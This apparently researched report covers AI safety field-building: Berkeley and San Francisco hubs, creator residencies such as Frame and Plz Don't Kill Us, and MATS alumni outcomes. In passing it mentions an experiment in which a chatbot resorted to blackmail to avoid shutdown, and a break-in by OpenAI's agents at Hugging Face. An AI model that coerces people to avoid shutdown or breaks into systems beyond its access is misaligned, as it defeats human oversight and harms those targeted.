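Choosing web software is a much smaller decision than choosing a research project, and neither study looked at AI safety, but the distances are still useful for laying out an office. Members on different floors of a hub may have little influence on each other unless they share a kitchen or a regular lunch. Letting people pick their own desks will probably produce clusters of people who already know each other's work. For group houses, the nearest evidence is a 1950 study of a housing estate by Festinger and colleagues,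 which Roche and her co-authors cite. Distances of only 22 to 88 feet largely determined who became friends there.

The two-year delay in Paris raises doubts about whether three-month residencies are long enough. But part of that delay must be the time it takes to write and publish a paper, and the 90-minute experiment suggests that people can find a partner much sooner.

### What the hubs have measured

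To measure their results, the hubs have mostly counted people and events. Mox held 377 events in its first year. It also quotes happy members from an August 2025 survey, but they are not a random sample. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first Astra cohort now work full-time in AI safety. But Astra also gives its fellows mentors, research managers and career support, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the building alone.

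Becker came closer to a useful estimate. METR had co-hosted a 300-person hackathon at Mox to test whether AI coding agents make programmers more productive, and he put the chance that it would never have happened without Mox at about 50%. He added that the hackathon had not been very helpful, which he blamed on METR's side. This is one friend's guess, but it covers both whether the event depended on the venue and whether it was worth holding. Other hubs could ask everyone who books a room the same two questions.

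Hubs could also copy the two studies fairly cheaply. A hub with more suitable applicants than desks could assign the desks at random, record who sat near whom, and ask a year or two later who had started a project together.

### Why Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices

Lightcone opened its offices in a Berkeley WeWork in August 2021, for people working on existential risk, effective altruism or rationality. It took three weeks to get them ready. Over 100 people had more or less permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the space at some point. Rent was $70,000 a month, about one and a half times what Lightcone needed to pay, because it wanted to be able to leave at short notice. Food and drink cost another $35,000 and contractors $5,000. With staff time, the total was about $116,000 a month, or a little under $1,200 for each regular user.

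Lightcone had planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel it had bought. Instead, in January 2023, Ben Pace told users the offices would close on 24 March. Lightcone later published the reasons he and Oliver Habryka had given on the offices' internal Slack.

Habryka had assumed that the community around the offices was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, which made "pouring gas into this existing engine" worthwhile. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse greatly strengthened his doubts. FTX's conduct seemed to him not very far from how the wider community treated honesty. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought dangerous AI closer. He could no longer justify work that would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate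 the things around us".

Some of his reasons concerned the offices themselves, which he feared had entrenched a social hierarchy. Social pressure had led him to keep out some interesting but slightly awkward people, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". Many alignment researchers had told him that they thought better away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work supported this. He also admitted that he might be rationalising his dislike of a community that had become more professional.

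Pace's objections were more practical. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at a site to know how it was doing, and Lightcone already had a second site. He also thought an office left little room for experiment, because its hosts had promised people a basic service and then had to keep out of their way. Some MATS fellows had used the offices for two and a half months, but he would have preferred to get to know people like them at a four-day workshop and then invest in a few. "People did not do much to invest in each other," he wrote, and few new projects had come from collaborations except between people with a long shared history.

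The offices had been open for only about 17 months when he wrote, less than the delay in Paris, but he would presumably have noticed a joint project long before anyone published it. The disappointment seems to be evidence against hubs in general, though the choice of members may explain part of it. In the final year, Pace had mostly invited people with good standing in the community, such as those with widely read research or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Selecting people on reputation involves little independent vetting. Pace later said that if the offices had existed when Sam Bankman-Fried was starting his trading firm, Bankman-Fried would probably have got a place.

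The two men didn't fully agree. Pace still thought the community was worth supporting and mainly wanted to spend the team's time on something better. Before the closure, he interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) and 13 other users. He learned of benefits he hadn't known about and became more hopeful about building something similar. FAR, now FAR.AI, went on to run its own Berkeley hub, FAR Labs, with a $280,000 grant listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space*.

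The Rose Garden Inn became Lighthaven after renovations that cost $7 million to $8 million. When a reader later asked how it differed from the offices that Lightcone had come to regret, Habryka replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, mainly hosts programmes, and gives permanent space to only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff. He was happy to support everyone in that group, which he couldn't have said of the offices. Lighthaven also holds large events for people from neighbouring communities. In 2023 Pace had said he wanted something similar, a continuous festival of workshops and retreats with perhaps a small office attached. But Lightcone also needed to fill a large building, because it had bought the inn before FTX collapsed.

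### Choices for an organiser

Habryka concluded from both projects that a venue should charge whenever possible, even if some worthwhile arrangements then fall through. He found that payment made relations with users "a lot less weird and sycophantic". People who have a desk as a favour may be less willing to complain than people who pay, because they worry about losing it.

Relying on fees can leave a hub less time for AI safety work. Austin Chen wrote that Mox spends a lot of its time looking for ways to pay its bills, such as leasing offices to tech start-ups, and that this was one reason it hadn't done some obvious things for AI safety. Even so, in early 2026 Mox earned about $100,000 a month and spent about $130,000, though it expected to break even by the end of the year. An $800 desk would take 16% of a MATS fellow's monthly stipend, and people between grants are even less able to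 pay. A hub could charge organisations the full price and individuals according to their income, much as CEEALAR does.

Paying customers also protect a hub if donors change their minds. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) blamed political constraints for cuts by Lightcone's institutional funders and asked individuals to donate.

**Open or by invitation.** Most hubs select their members, partly because researchers want neighbours who understand their work. The two proximity studies suggest that a hub can easily be too selective, since people gained most from neighbours unlike themselves. Mox has found a workable compromise by choosing its members but opening many of its events, such as effective altruism meetups and a reading group on machine learning papers, to non-members. According to its announcement, staff of partner organisations can also use the space free twice a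 month.

A researcher who comes to Berkeley for three months, perhaps from abroad, will find it hard to rent a room, so the Visiting Fellowship's housing is useful. The case for providing housing is weaker when a programme lasts a year or more, because a resident who loses their place in it may also lose their home and most of their nearby friends, and may put up with mistreatment to avoid this. A housing allowance gives people more independence, as long as they can find somewhere to rent. Organisers who provide rooms can at least let residents stay for a fixed period after they leave the programme.

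### One city or several

Berkeley's success came partly from drawing people away from other cities. In the late 2010s, organisers of rationalist groups elsewhere complained that the Berkeley community was recruiting their best people faster than they could replace them. Melbourne had built what may have been the largest rationalist community outside the Bay Area, with shared houses, start-ups and charities, before most of its leading members left at about the same time. Seattle lost many people too. In Vancouver, several people came back from Bay Area workshops inspired, then grew depressed because they believed nothing similar could exist at home. A New York organiser had stopped building up his local group because he expected anyone he recruited to leave for Berkeley.

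These recollections come from people who stayed behind, and not everyone agreed with them. Another New Yorker came home from a workshop with new energy and improved the weekly meetings. He pointed out that people also moved the other way, including his wife. Someone else replied that the thriving community people imagined in Berkeley existed only at the workshops, and that participants who lived in Berkeley felt just as low afterwards. Those who left Melbourne had decided that they could do more about existential risk in California, and some of them may well have been right.

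Large clusters seem to make people slightly more productive. Among American inventors, moving to a cluster twice the size is associated with roughly 5% more patents. An organiser may reasonably move for that gain and for the jobs, but the group they leave loses someone who brought in new people every year. Funders should count both the gain and the loss, because a researcher's move from Melbourne to Berkeley doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

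San Francisco now competes with Berkeley. Mox's founders chose it because the AI companies, start-ups and funders are there, and Becker thinks Constellation should move there too. Chen agreed, but didn't expect it to move soon. The Bay Area as a whole attracts people as strongly as ever. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how a group with new funding decided in late November 2026 to launch a two-week programme in San Francisco for would-be founders of AI safety organisations, although one organiser had to fly in from the other side of the world. The group had about a week to prepare and found 30 participants.

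Supporting a local group can cost much less than a hub. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support* lists a recommended grant of £14,500 to cover an Oxford student group's fees at a shared office. Giving a group its own premises can cost far more. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* records $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for Harvard's AI safety group for one year.

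If Catalini is right that people need to be in the same place mainly to find each other, a programme could bring them together for a few weeks and then help them keep working together from home. Visa rules already push some foreign participants towards this. Canadians in Vancouver found it hard to settle in the United States, which is probably why their group lost fewer people than Seattle's did. Mox now plans to bring in international experts on temporary J-1 exchange visas, and some of them may take their new contacts back to groups that have few.

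## Residencies for online content creators

In 2026, people worried about AI tried the content house, where online creators live and work together, at least twice in the Bay Area. The Frame Fellowship, which the hub Mox helped set up, brought 11 creators to San Francisco in January, and Plz Don't Kill Us brought nearly 60 to Lighthaven in July. Both programmes were meant to reach ordinary viewers, whereas earlier fellowships had mostly trained people to do research or advise lawmakers.

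### Why funders turned to the public

For about a decade, technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and government agencies. It seems to have had much less effect on public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

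By early 2026, people on both the left and the right had become angry with AI companies, so campaigners had a more receptive audience. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI might escape human control, decided there was plenty of such research but too few people who could explain it.

The British campaign group ControlAI had already found that it reached far more people by paying established creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it commissioned from a creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million.

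The financial case came from Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which Manifund published in September 2025. They proposed measuring videos in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, where

*quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, the field's best-known YouTuber. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches the one the funder wants to spread. If 27,000 people start a one-minute clip and watch a third of it on average, the clip gets 9,000 viewer-minutes before weighting. A funder who values ten minutes of the clip as much as one minute of Miles would set fidelity at 0.1, which cuts the total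 to 900.

On this measure, good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote an existing video produced only about eight ordinary minutes per dollar. Mox used a similar estimate, 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, to advertise a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators as "attention arbitrage". In Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, Chen recalled thinking there ought to be "something like MATS, but for TikTok creators". Akshyae Singh, a recent graduate who had turned down a consulting job to work on AI safety, took up the idea and started Frame with Chen.

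In the same estimates, the most cost-effective creators earned their own advertising revenue or made well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Short clips did worse, which gave funders a reason to be wary of TikTok. But one short-form creator replied that Chen and Abramovitch had overstated the cost of the clips threefold and understated viewing time tenfold. With those corrections, the creator's score rose from 18 to 389, which would put it above most of the long-form channels. The quality weights are also largely subjective, so the exact ranking is of little use to funders.

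Most creators work alone, and beginners have to learn scriptwriting, editing and how recommendation algorithms work all at once. Living together is supposed to help, because they can try out ideas on each other, appear in each other's videos and ask researchers to check a claim. The organisers also hoped to find people whom viewers would trust more than the field's usual spokesmen. One fellow at Plz Don't Kill Us complained that many AI safety people, like Mark Zuckerberg, talk like robots. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who was born in Kenya and has spent most of her adult life in London, mostly discusses AI through its effect on jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, and few of her followers are likely to visit LessWrong.

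### Two very different houses

Frame's first cohort ran for eight weeks between January and March 2026. Singh and his colleagues chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) describes a pool of YouTubers, TikTok creators and people with backgrounds in law, journalism and defence. Most of those chosen were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. At least 60% of what they made during the programme had to concern AI's effects on society, and videos about automation at work and about extinction both counted.

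Frame held most of its mentoring in the first week so that fellows could spend the rest of their time making things. They also met every week to make something together. Sharing a house was the fellows' own idea, and Singh thinks it brought them closer than separate flats would have. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, promised flights, housing, a stipend and meals. Yet shortly before the start, one accepted applicant was still trying to raise money on Manifund for travel, accommodation and basic living costs. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear, so creators should get the terms in writing before giving up a flat or a job.

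Plz Don't Kill Us was larger and much looser. Aella, a blogger who researches and writes about sex, and Ronny Fernandez organised it, and MIRI partly funded it. Fellows lived rent-free at Lighthaven but had to leave if they didn't post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm each day. The video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't needlessly cruel or negligently misinformed, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* also mentions a $2,000 stipend.

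| | Frame, first cohort | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 1 month |
| Participants | 11 | Nearly 60 |
| Housing | Fellows chose to share a house | Everyone lived at Lighthaven |
| Subject | 60% of output on AI's effects on society | Anything |
| Output | Over 260 pieces | One video per person per day, at most about 1,800 |
| Views | Over 7 million, by Frame's estimate | One video passed 6 million; total unknown |

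Aella and Fernandez made nearly all the admissions decisions. The application form included a compulsory question about sex with a cow. The organiser keltan said the question let people who would be shocked by the other attendees rule themselves out before they arrived. It probably did, but it will also have put off some creators with religious or conservative audiences, whom the field has few other ways to reach.

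At one Saturday-night "torture potluck", guests volunteered for unpleasant experiences, including waterboarding. Nobody was hurt, and Fernandez said the organisers learned of the waterboarding only afterwards. More than a dozen fellows told Transformer that they were having an unusually good time.

The organisers let fellows choose their subjects because they thought followers can tell when a creator is reading out someone else's message. They hoped that a few fellows would become interested in AI of their own accord and bring it up with audiences who already trusted them. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, did so when she covered the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. The organisers also wanted lasting friendships with creators who might become famous. "If we ever need to call on them,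 then we can," keltan said. Frame's quota gave a funder more certainty about what it was paying for, but a creator who posts about AI because of a quota may stop when the programme ends.

### Reading the view counts

Frame's fellows produced 260 pieces, about 24 each, or three a week per fellow. The pieces received seven million views, an average of about 27,000 each, which may not be typical of a single piece.

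One fellow can supply much of a cohort's total views. Mateus De Sousa went from an average of 20,000 views per video to 200,000. If he had made 24 videos that all performed at the higher level, they would have brought in 4.8 million of the 7 million views, and the other ten fellows would have averaged about 9,300 views per piece, a third of the figure for the whole group. This is only an illustration, since his videos didn't all do that well. A programme could show how views were spread across its fellows by publishing the median and each fellow's total alongside the sum.

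The July bootcamp is a more extreme case. A TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, already an experienced science communicator, received more than 6 million views, nearly as many as everything Frame's fellows made. Spread over 1,800 videos, those views would raise the average by more than 3,000, though most fellows never went viral. A single well-produced video can draw as many views. One that 80,000 Hours made about *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might overtake humanity, had 8.9 million by the end of 2025.

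NessAiver's video also shows that view counts are a poor measure of what viewers came to believe. It was about false claims over how much water data centres use, so some viewers may well have come away less worried about AI. The most popular video on the bootcamp's own feed was a comedy sketch about a woman whose best friend turns on her for texting an ex-boyfriend. Even among videos about AI risk, packaging can affect views more than content does. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told creators at a Frame event about a video that had flopped. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

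Keltan hoped that the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp would get more views per dollar than advertising. Stipends for 60 people would cost $120,000. Lighthaven's usual charge of $100 to $250 per person per day would add $186,000 to $465,000 over 31 days, though the organisers may have paid much less. Chen and Abramovitch put the price of a 15-second YouTube view at 3 cents, so the total would buy between 10 and 20 million views. The bootcamp would have needed two or three successes on NessAiver's scale to match that. However, a creator may keep an audience for years after the bootcamp, whereas advertising brings views only while someone is paying for it.

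Actions are a better measure of results than video views, and some are easy to count. Michael Trazzi, a Frame fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Three universities contacted Veronica Hylak, another fellow, about her videos on people who develop psychosis after using chatbots.

A content house would need an experiment to find out whether its creators change beliefs, and it could copy one that political scientists have run. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators between August and December 2024. They varied whether the recommended creators posted mostly about politics, mostly about other things or never about politics, and they offered some participants, chosen at random, money to follow the creators. The study had 4,716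 participants. Those rewarded for following progressive creators became more politically engaged and more favourable to progressive policies, according to Gizmodo's *Non-Political Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audiences’ Politics, Study Finds*.

The experiment is a close parallel because it was originally planned to test messages from a fellowship for creators, the Better Internet Initiative (Chmel, Kim and Marshall, 2024, *How Social Media Influencers Shape the Politics of Young Adults*). It gives some support for building up a trusted creator over months, but is much weaker evidence about the effect of one 15-second clip on a stranger. Progressive policies were also already more familiar to most Americans than extinction by AI is. With a few thousand dollars, a programme could recommend its fellows' channels to a random half of a survey panel and question everyone again three months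 later.

### Later funding and the second cohort

Singh reports that 60% of Frame's 11 fellows (six or seven people) received funding, contracts or partnerships after the programme. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, paid for De Sousa to continue for a year, and Seismic hired him for content strategy. ControlAI and BlueDot also provided support.

These organisations already wanted more videos about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a media accelerator in 2025 and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. The 60% therefore shows that people in the field liked the fellows' work and that Frame introduced the fellows to the right funders. A creator who can live on advertising or subscriptions has stronger evidence that the public wants the videos.

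Fellows told Singh that eight weeks were too short, and he had underestimated the time reimbursements and visa rules would take. Mentors had mostly given one-off sessions, so he planned to match them with particular creators. The second cohort had 14 fellows and ran for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November. It added a track for creators who work inside AI safety organisations. One fellow joined MATS to help it attract applicants, and another worked with the Center for AI Safety.

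It is too early to know how many of them will find lasting work. Comparing their view counts with the first cohort's will also be difficult, because the second cohort included a former CNBC correspondent and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. Such people may reach millions of viewers even without Frame's training.

### Paying creators directly

An organisation that mainly wants to reach a large audience doesn't need to house creators. ControlAI, for example, sponsored videos by creators who already had an audience. *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) proposed doing the same with more than 100 small creators, most with 10,000 to 100,000 followers. Each would turn a briefing on a research paper into a video in their own style, and Singh's team would check it for accuracy before publication.

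Payment would depend on views a week after posting: $100 for 5,000 to 50,000, $200 for 50,000 to 100,000 and $400 above that. A video with 5,000 views would cost $20 per thousand, and one with a million would cost 40 cents. A video with Frame's average of 27,000 views would cost $3.70 per thousand, well below the $10 to $30 that Singh gives for ordinary advertising. This scale limits the sponsor's loss on a failed video, but it encourages creators to aim for 100,000 views and gives them little reason to care whether anyone understood the paper. Six days before its deadline, the proposal had attracted no donations. By then Singh had tested the method on ten creators, who got about a million views in total.

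Creators don't necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He wanted his viewers to hear several opinions, and he had also done unsponsored interviews with critics of the AI companies' hype. Few small creators could be as relaxed about a sponsor's opinion, because a single $400 payment matters more to them.

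### Reach, accuracy and room to disagree

Fernandez had doubts about mass persuasion before he ran a programme for it. In his essay *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, he counts himself among the promoters of a moral panic, justified or not, and notes that such people have a poor record. Days before applications opened in April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An online account in the suspect's name had posted about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Fernandez spent eight hours deciding whether to abandon the project.

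He decided to go ahead because he thinks companies are gambling with everyone's lives and people should know. He accepts that videos made to spread widely will be less careful than essays on LessWrong. The objection he takes most seriously is that sceptics judge a cause by the average argument they meet, so many weak videos could make a good case look bad. He considers this too clever to outweigh a simple argument in favour. But the objection isn't especially clever, and one of his own fellows, an opera singer named Becca, had a version of it. She felt embarrassed at a July protest against the AI race and said it made the protesters easy to mock.

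Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack on Altman may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. If so, that is a reason to give viewers something lawful and useful to do. Fernandez promised to correct fellows who misled people by accident, to disown those who kept doing so through negligence, and not to tolerate any incitement to violence.

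He also worried about indoctrinating the fellows. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," he told Transformer, adding that organisers will create one by accident unless they try hard not to. He and his colleagues repeatedly told fellows that they didn't have to post about AI, and he said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made that argument. Many of the posters at the July protest came from the bootcamp.

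Innocent explanations are possible: many videos had nothing to do with AI, the reporter did not see them all, and people who think the danger is nonsense have little reason to apply to a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us. Still, nearly every fellow the reporter asked had applied because of Aella, and Fernandez admitted that people who think an organiser is cool have an incentive to agree with that organiser. The fellows also lived in the organisers' venue and met experts who mostly shared the organisers' fears.

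An invitation to disagree is probably not enough to overcome all that. Organisers could invite a few mentors who think the risk is small, or ask fellows for their views anonymously before they arrive and again some months after they leave. If the fellows had changed their minds in the same direction, the organisers would at least know that the house had an effect, and they could ask which arguments had persuaded the fellows.

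### The charge of manufactured grassroots support

Astroturfing is organising a campaign to look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. When applications for Plz Don't Kill Us opened, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the core of the movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Both men have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Sacks had recently launched a political fund, or super PAC, devoted to AI.

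Most of the fellows and organisers were unconcerned when Transformer put the charge to them. Camden, one of the fellows, said, "That does fit the technical definition." Wyn, another fellow, replied that artists have always needed someone's money and that audiences still decide whom they like. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, was less comfortable, pointing out that the bootcamp was another expensive project on a Californian compound and asking whether everyone would assume it was a psychological operation.

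"Dark money" usually means political spending from a hidden source, and the charge of secrecy is weak for the best-known backers. MIRI's support for the bootcamp is public, as are Frame's quota and its links with Manifund and Mox. But a teenager who comes across a funny clip on TikTok sees none of this. Wyn's comparison with a record company paying for an album doesn't address the problem, because the company mostly wants to sell music, while MIRI wants to change policy.

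Sacks's version of the charge is harder to reconcile with what people worry about. Seismic found that the public cared more about jobs and relationships than about extinction, the danger on which MIRI has spent its money. If people dislike AI mainly for reasons other than extinction, campaigners for AI safety can hardly have created most of that dislike. The charge is stronger for extinction alone, since a few donors pay for much of the material on that subject. Critics of the AI industry's political spending could make a similar complaint, as Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have all backed super PACs that attack the "doomers".

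Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's firm, also trains people to shape what the public sees. The firm says its New Media Fellowship took 65 of more than 2,000 applicants for its first cohort. The second cohort ran from 20 April to 12 June 2026. According to the firm's announcement of the programme, fellows share their work at dinners and events in San Francisco, and some may work on a product launch at a company in which the firm has invested. They don't have to live together or post every day, and the programme's commercial purpose is fairly obvious. The fellowship makes it hard for Andreessen to object to training creators as such, though it doesn't refute the complaint about Plz Don't Kill Us.

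Disclosing the funding would answer much of the reasonable criticism. A creator could name the programme on their profile and in any video about AI made while it is paying them, as NBC did when its Tarbell fellow reported on a donor. This might reduce views somewhat, but it would also protect the creator, because followers who later learn about the money from a hostile source may feel deceived by someone they trusted.

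## What alumni went on to do

The creator residencies are too new to have much of a record. MATS has run research fellowships since late 2021 and seems to have published more about its alumni than any other programme in the field. In early 2026, MATS said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. Those percentages don't cover all of the 446 fellows it had trained by then.

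### Who is in the 80%

In another advert for the same summer programme, MATS specified that both figures covered alumni who had graduated before 2025. The cutoff is reasonable because many later fellows were still in an extension, but it means that we can't take 80% of 446 and conclude that 357 people had found jobs. Ryan Kidd came close to doing this in January 2026, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of the 446 had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He then explained that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. He thought about 98% had work of some kind.

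By the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers had taken part and 75% of alumni worked in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS gives no reason for the lower percentage. The figure may now include people who have only just finished, or newer cohorts may be finding it harder to get work. MATS could test these explanations by publishing the share of each cohort working in the field a year after finishing.

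### What alumni told MATS

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied (46%). Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% is close to the later headline figure, but more than a third of the people in that group had no employer.

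The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. MATS must have asked about 157 people, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

Some jobs were also hard to classify. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, so they had gone from a full-time fellowship to a part-time one.

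Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Through MATS, 63% had met a research collaborator, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection listed in the survey. Nearly half still wanted more introductions to collaborators.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. It asked alumni how MATS had helped them, and MATS counted the answers:

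| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni gave 126 answers in total, so at least a few people gave more than one. Skill was the most common single answer, as it had been in 2024. But alumni named the CV, the connections or the reference 75 times in total, and all three help an employer notice or trust a candidate. That fits what hiring managers told MATS about how much they rely on people they know. These are alumni's own impressions, and keen or successful alumni were more likely to take part. The answers also don't show whether alumni would have done as well without MATS.

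MATS could match 106 of the respondents to the fourth cohort or a later one. The table combines some cohorts because a few had only four or six respondents.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | Published anything since MATS | Paper at a leading conference | Received funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 23 | 74% | 43% | 65% |
| 7 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% |

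The later cohorts' much weaker results partly reflect how recently they took part. Cohort 8 took part in the summer of 2025 and had barely had time to write a paper, let alone get it through conference review. The calculation also counts missing answers as "no". Funding probably also fell because MATS now pays for the extension itself, so newer alumni have had less reason to apply for grants.

### Fellows who found no work

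The least favorable results come from the MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024. MATS followed up with the extension's 36 fellows about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had found no paid work. If everyone who didn't reply had paid work, the share of the whole cohort without it would be 8%, but people without work may have been too embarrassed to reply.

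Almost all the fellows who answered an earlier survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and succeeded, though one person got a non-safety technical job at one. A third of respondents were doing independent research, some while looking for something permanent, and 22% were in PhD programmes.

These fellows had already passed a competitive selection twice, and about three-quarters of the cohort had published their results in some form. MATS thought that some had no backup when their first plan failed, while others lacked the experience that employers wanted or struggled to move from a supervised programme to a job in industry. It said the unemployment showed that it had partly failed to prepare fellows for leaving, and it proposed regular career coaching during the extension. It also wanted to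 identify early which fellows were most at risk, such as those with visa problems.

Hiring conditions have changed since then. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that the research nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. His figure of 98% in work is far higher than the 2024 result, but it covers people who finished up to four years earlier, most of whom had much longer than five months to find work.

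Some alumni had a bad time even though they were not unemployed. In the 2024 survey, one described MATS as a slightly negative experience that had made them feel they had no place in the field. Another had applied for years to every AI safety job that fitted their circumstances, and had found short-term grants too stressful. An organiser who reports only the percentage of alumni working in the field would count the second as a success while they held a grant.

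### From one fellowship to the next

The broadest study of alumni beyond MATS is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. During a summer project, probably in 2025, Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, which he estimates is between a third and a half of everyone who took part. Of the 647, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship (12.4% before and 11.1% afterwards, including a few who did both). The table shows the five largest programmes.

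| Fellowship | Alumni found | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People tend to do MATS after other programmes and ERA before them. The ERA result surprised Clay, who considers the programme about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. ERA may be a good first fellowship, but the figures could also mean that its alumni have more trouble finding jobs straight away.

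Clay also counted how often people moved directly between each pair of programmes. On the technical side, MATS had 13 links with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills. On the policy side, GovAI had 13 with ERA, nine with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and seven with Talos. The network therefore seems to have two centres, MATS for technical research and GovAI for governance. ERA and Talos have links with both, so a governance fellow has some chance of meeting people who know the technical side.

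The links are only a rough guide. Clay found 12 IAPS alumni, four of whom had done another fellowship, which is hard to reconcile with nine links between IAPS and GovAI. Either his list of IAPS alumni is incomplete or he counted some people twice. He has probably also missed many links with introductory programmes, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

He thought it inefficient that one in nine alumni did another fellowship at the same level. One commenter compared repeating a fellowship to a student doing several internships, and reported that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Another wondered how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money. A grant would suit them better and free their place for a newcomer who needs a mentor.

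Clay's preliminary estimate put 80% of the alumni still in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This matches MATS's own figure almost exactly, but it is weaker confirmation than it appears. Asked on the EA Forum how he had defined working in AI safety, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also found only 218 people from MATS, while MATS counted 446. One reader suspected that many of the others had left the field and no longer thought MATS worth listing, and MATS's surveys probably miss the same people.

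Other programmes publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows in total and names 27 who work on risks from advanced AI, at places such as Apollo Research, the RAND Corporation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Applicants can see from such a list which employers have hired ERA fellows, but they can't work out their own chances. Such lists also go out of date, and this one still places Claire Dennis at GovAI, although she has moved to Microsoft according to ERA's own profile of her.

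### New organisations and new money

The best-known organisation to come out of MATS is Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, took part in the winter of 2022–23. He says founders need to know and trust each other, and it is hard to find people who share your research interests and are also pleasant to work with. At MATS, he and his future colleagues could watch each other's research progress "without having to commit to anything in particular".

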